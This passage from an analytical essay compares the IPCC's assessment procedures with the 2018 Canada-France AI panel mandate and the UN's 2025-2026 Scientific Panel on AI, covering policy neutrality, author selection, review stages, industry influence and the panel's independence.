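| Timing | A full assessment every five to eight years, plus special reports | When members ask |

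The comparison is a little unfair to the mandate, because the IPCC adopted these principles ten years after its creation and has kept amending its rules. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* recounts that in 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked an outside body, the InterAcademy Council, to review the whole process. The IPCC changed its procedures twice the following year.

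A fairer comparison is with the UN General Assembly's 1988 resolution, which also has no rules on authors, review or approval. But the Assembly asked the heads of the IPCC's two parent bodies to start work immediately on a review of five subjects, and told the Secretary-General to report back at its next yearly session. The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990. The mandate sets no first task or deadline, so it is weaker than the 1988 resolution even as a founding text.

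### Neutral assessment and policy advice

The June 2018 statement may well have borrowed from the IPCC's principles. The IPCC assesses "scientific, technical and socio-economic information", and the Government of Canada used the same phrase, without the hyphen, for what the study group would analyse. The December mandate dropped the phrase, which was the clearest sign of borrowing in either text.

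The mandate departed further from the IPCC model on policy. Under the IPCC's principles, reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", although they can cover facts that bear on a particular policy. For example, a report can estimate how far a carbon tax would cut emissions but cannot recommend that governments introduce one. The mandate's aim, to "guide AI policy development", would have allowed an AI panel to recommend policies as well as estimate their effects.

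On this point the mandate is closer to the IPCC of 1988 than to that of 2018. The General Assembly originally asked for a "review and recommendations", including possible elements of a climate treaty. When the IPCC's bureau first met in February 1989, the panel had a working group devoted to the "formulation of response strategies" (IPCC 1989). Hughes explains that after the first assessment, the UN transferred the job of formulating policy responses to a separate negotiating committee, whose work led to the UN climate convention of 1992.

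The IPCC could leave policy to others partly because another body was dealing with it. No such body existed for AI in 2018, which helps explain why Canada and France wanted their panel to give some guidance. But it also meant that the panel was the only body that governments worried about unwelcome rules could object to.

### A report on the future of work

If one member asked for a report on the future of work, one of the mandate's eight themes, the IPCC's procedure would begin with a scoping meeting, where experts and officials draft an outline. The member governments would then decide together whether to go ahead, and would agree the scope, schedule and budget. These steps would settle whether the report covered wages as well as job losses. Under the mandate, the request is the only step, and no one has the power to narrow or refuse it.

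The mandate has no rule on who chooses the experts. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate them, and the bureau of the relevant working group selects authors from the lists, adding other names if it needs to. Under the IPCC procedures, each group of authors should reflect a range of views and regions, and normally include two or more people from developing countries. This mix would matter for a report on jobs because, as Kohler and colleagues point out, poorer countries have their own worry that automation may close off cheap manufacturing as a route to growth.

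IPCC authors then write a draft from existing research. They have to describe competing views with significant scientific support and use standard wording for how certain a finding is. If economists disagreed about whether AI would destroy more jobs than it created, readers would learn about the disagreement and the arguments on each side. Under the mandate, the AI panel's authors could have done the same, commissioned a survey, or relied on a consultancy's forecast.

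Unlike the IPCC's procedures, the mandate has no review stage. At the IPCC, experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft of a report, and governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Each government has to send a single set of comments, so its labour and industry ministries would need to agree on them. Editors who had no part in writing a chapter help to ensure that it is balanced, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

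Finally, governments would accept the full report and go through the summary line by line. A minister who disliked a sentence about job losses could press for softer wording, but the summary could not contradict the full report. Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, interviewed nine IPCC contributors, and those who worked on the physical science thought this rule defeats political attempts to weaken the summary. Governments do still get phrases deleted. It is unclear whether governments would have seen IPAI's text before publication, let alone approved it.

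Industry's role would have been a further problem. Business and environmental groups could once intervene in the IPCC's line-by-line sessions. According to Hughes, this changed in 1995, when contacts between an American industry group and the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations seemed to be holding up the approval of a summary. Such groups can now nominate authors and comment on drafts, but only as observers. Canada and France wanted industry as a partner from the start, so they would have needed a rule on what AI companies could do when a report threatened the companies' business.

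GPAI ended up sharing one of the IPCC's weaknesses. Each IPCC working group has a small support unit funded by the government of the group's co-chair from a developed country. Hughes finds that, as a result, the research networks and scientific outlook of the institutions hosting these units have dominated the reports. GPAI's expert centres in Montreal and Paris had a similar role, and other members made much the same complaint about them.

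### Whether the model suits AI

Chivot, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, did not think the IPCC was a suitable model. She argued that climate science has "an objective truth" for scientists to assess, whereas the main disputes about AI are ethical and no panel can settle them. She also argued that experts cannot determine how much economic disruption a country should accept in exchange for technological progress. She wanted the G7 to put its effort into joint research between AI laboratories, and pointed out that EU countries already belonged to several similar initiatives.

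This is partly right, but the contrast between the two subjects is too sharp. Whether a hiring program rejects more women than men is a factual question, and so is how many translators have lost work. Climate policy also involves many value judgements. Scientists can calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before reaching a given temperature, but, as Bremer and Wagner note, the choice of temperature is political. The IPCC leaves that choice to governments and works out its consequences. An AI panel could have treated job losses in the same way.

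The objection applies more strongly to the mandate than to a faithful copy of the IPCC. The mandate includes "equity, responsibility and public good" among its themes but omits policy neutrality, which would have helped keep the experts away from questions they could not answer as experts.

By contrast, Miailhe, writing two weeks after the announcement, saw the uncertainty about AI as a reason to have a panel. He thought AI resembled climate change because both were complex, uncertain and open to conflicting interpretations, and that a panel could build up a base of facts and benchmarks for measuring progress. He credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for the policies that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement.

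He had reservations about the IPCC too. Critics had called its statements of certainty imprecise and too dependent on value judgements, and had accused it of paying little attention to political and cultural differences when it summarised research. He also wanted closer scrutiny of "grey literature", work that has not been peer-reviewed. In AI, he wrote, this included serious reports by national academies and articles that spread fear and had little scientific merit. Excluding all of it would have been simple, but the panel would have missed useful work in such a fast-moving field, so it would have needed a rule for telling the good from the bad.

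Kohler and colleagues went further and redesigned the institution. They wanted a UN body open to all countries, with scientists nominated by governments. Companies and civil society groups could observe and submit material but could not vote on the final reports. To help poorer countries take part, richer ones would pay for travel and training, which had made up about half of the IPCC's early budget.

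The panel proposed in the paper would have three working groups. One would monitor and forecast what AI systems can do, another would study the effects on society, and the third would review which policies worked. The first group would have covered the subject most obviously missing from the mandate's themes. Countries would report regularly on their own AI developments, and the panel would do no original research. A separate UN research organisation could advise governments that lacked expertise. The paper recommends cycles of under five years, with special reports on unexpected advances and a group to look for early warning signs of transformative AI.

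The boldest proposal was to give up consensus. Kohler and colleagues feared that a few minor countries could block findings they disliked and reduce the reports to whatever everyone could accept. They preferred one vote per country and a qualified majority, with a threshold above half. They thought a simple majority would make the reports less authoritative and might put off large powers.

Bremer and Wagner consider the governments' agreement on each summary arguably a greater achievement than the assessment itself. Majority voting would be quicker, but an outvoted government would not have agreed to the summary. If the United States or China were outvoted, the panel might have a stronger report but much less influence.

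### The change of name

By the time the foraus paper came out in October 2019, the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. Its name no longer included "international" or "panel", and it had lost most of its resemblance to the IPCC.

The new name was in use at least seven months before the United States joined in May 2020, so Brookings has the order of events wrong when it says American membership led to the name. In its account, the Trump administration did not want any association with the IPCC and climate change.

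American dislike of the IPCC is a plausible reason for the name change, but not an established one. The United States was already resisting the project in 2019, and Canada and France might have changed the name to try to win it over. Kohler and colleagues suggest that American opposition may have prevented the panel's launch at Biarritz that August, but they do not connect the name with climate change. Brookings cites no document or official for its claim. Canada and France may instead have chosen "partnership" because it better described a body that would work with the OECD and run practical projects.

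### What the UN borrowed from the IPCC

The UN returned to the idea of an expert panel in 2025 and paid more attention to the rules. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel publishes an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report based on existing research. Its remit excludes military uses of AI.

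The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Inquirer quotes an American official as saying that the country would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. However, UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* explains that the panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

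The United Nations (2026) released the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), they chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. In this respect the panel is much closer to the IPCC than IPAI would have been under the mandate.

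The UN's AI panel is further from the climate panel in its relations with governments. Governments do not sit on the panel, and the resolution gives them no power to review its drafts or approve its findings. The co-chairs only have to hear governments' views, up to twice a year. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence.

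The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. It therefore began work in 2026 with some of the same questions open as in the 2018 mandate, including how to review a draft and what to do when the experts disagree. It also had to produce a report within months, whereas the IPCC takes years.

Some of these gaps showed in the panel's first report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not demonstrated its independence from governments or companies. The panel's report names its funders, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but not to publish them, and the report contains no individual declarations. This matters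 because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the report smooths over disagreement, noting only that "no member endorses every point". They write that it relies heavily on evidence from AI developers and people close to those developers, although it warns about developers assessing their own systems. This is a new version of Miailhe's problem with grey literature. They acknowledge that none of this is evidence that any company or government has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

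Copying more of the IPCC's procedures would fix some of this but would also have drawbacks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of one body drawing together many independent risk models. But they shared the common worry that political pressure leads the IPCC to understate risks. They expected developers to put pressure on an AI panel too, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the dangers of their own systems.

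Some of the caution comes from the scientists themselves. Bremer and Wagner's interviewees said the IPCC summarises many climate models and cuts off the most extreme results. Their sample was small and leaned towards senior men from richer countries, but foraus had made a similar criticism of the IPCC in 2019. This habit could be a serious weakness in an AI panel, since some of the outcomes people most want it to warn them about are unlikely.

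Bremer and Wagner also found that the IPCC's three working groups had become rigid, and that subjects that did not fit within one group, such as cities and oceans, had needed special reports. The mandate's vagueness about working groups was an advantage in this respect.
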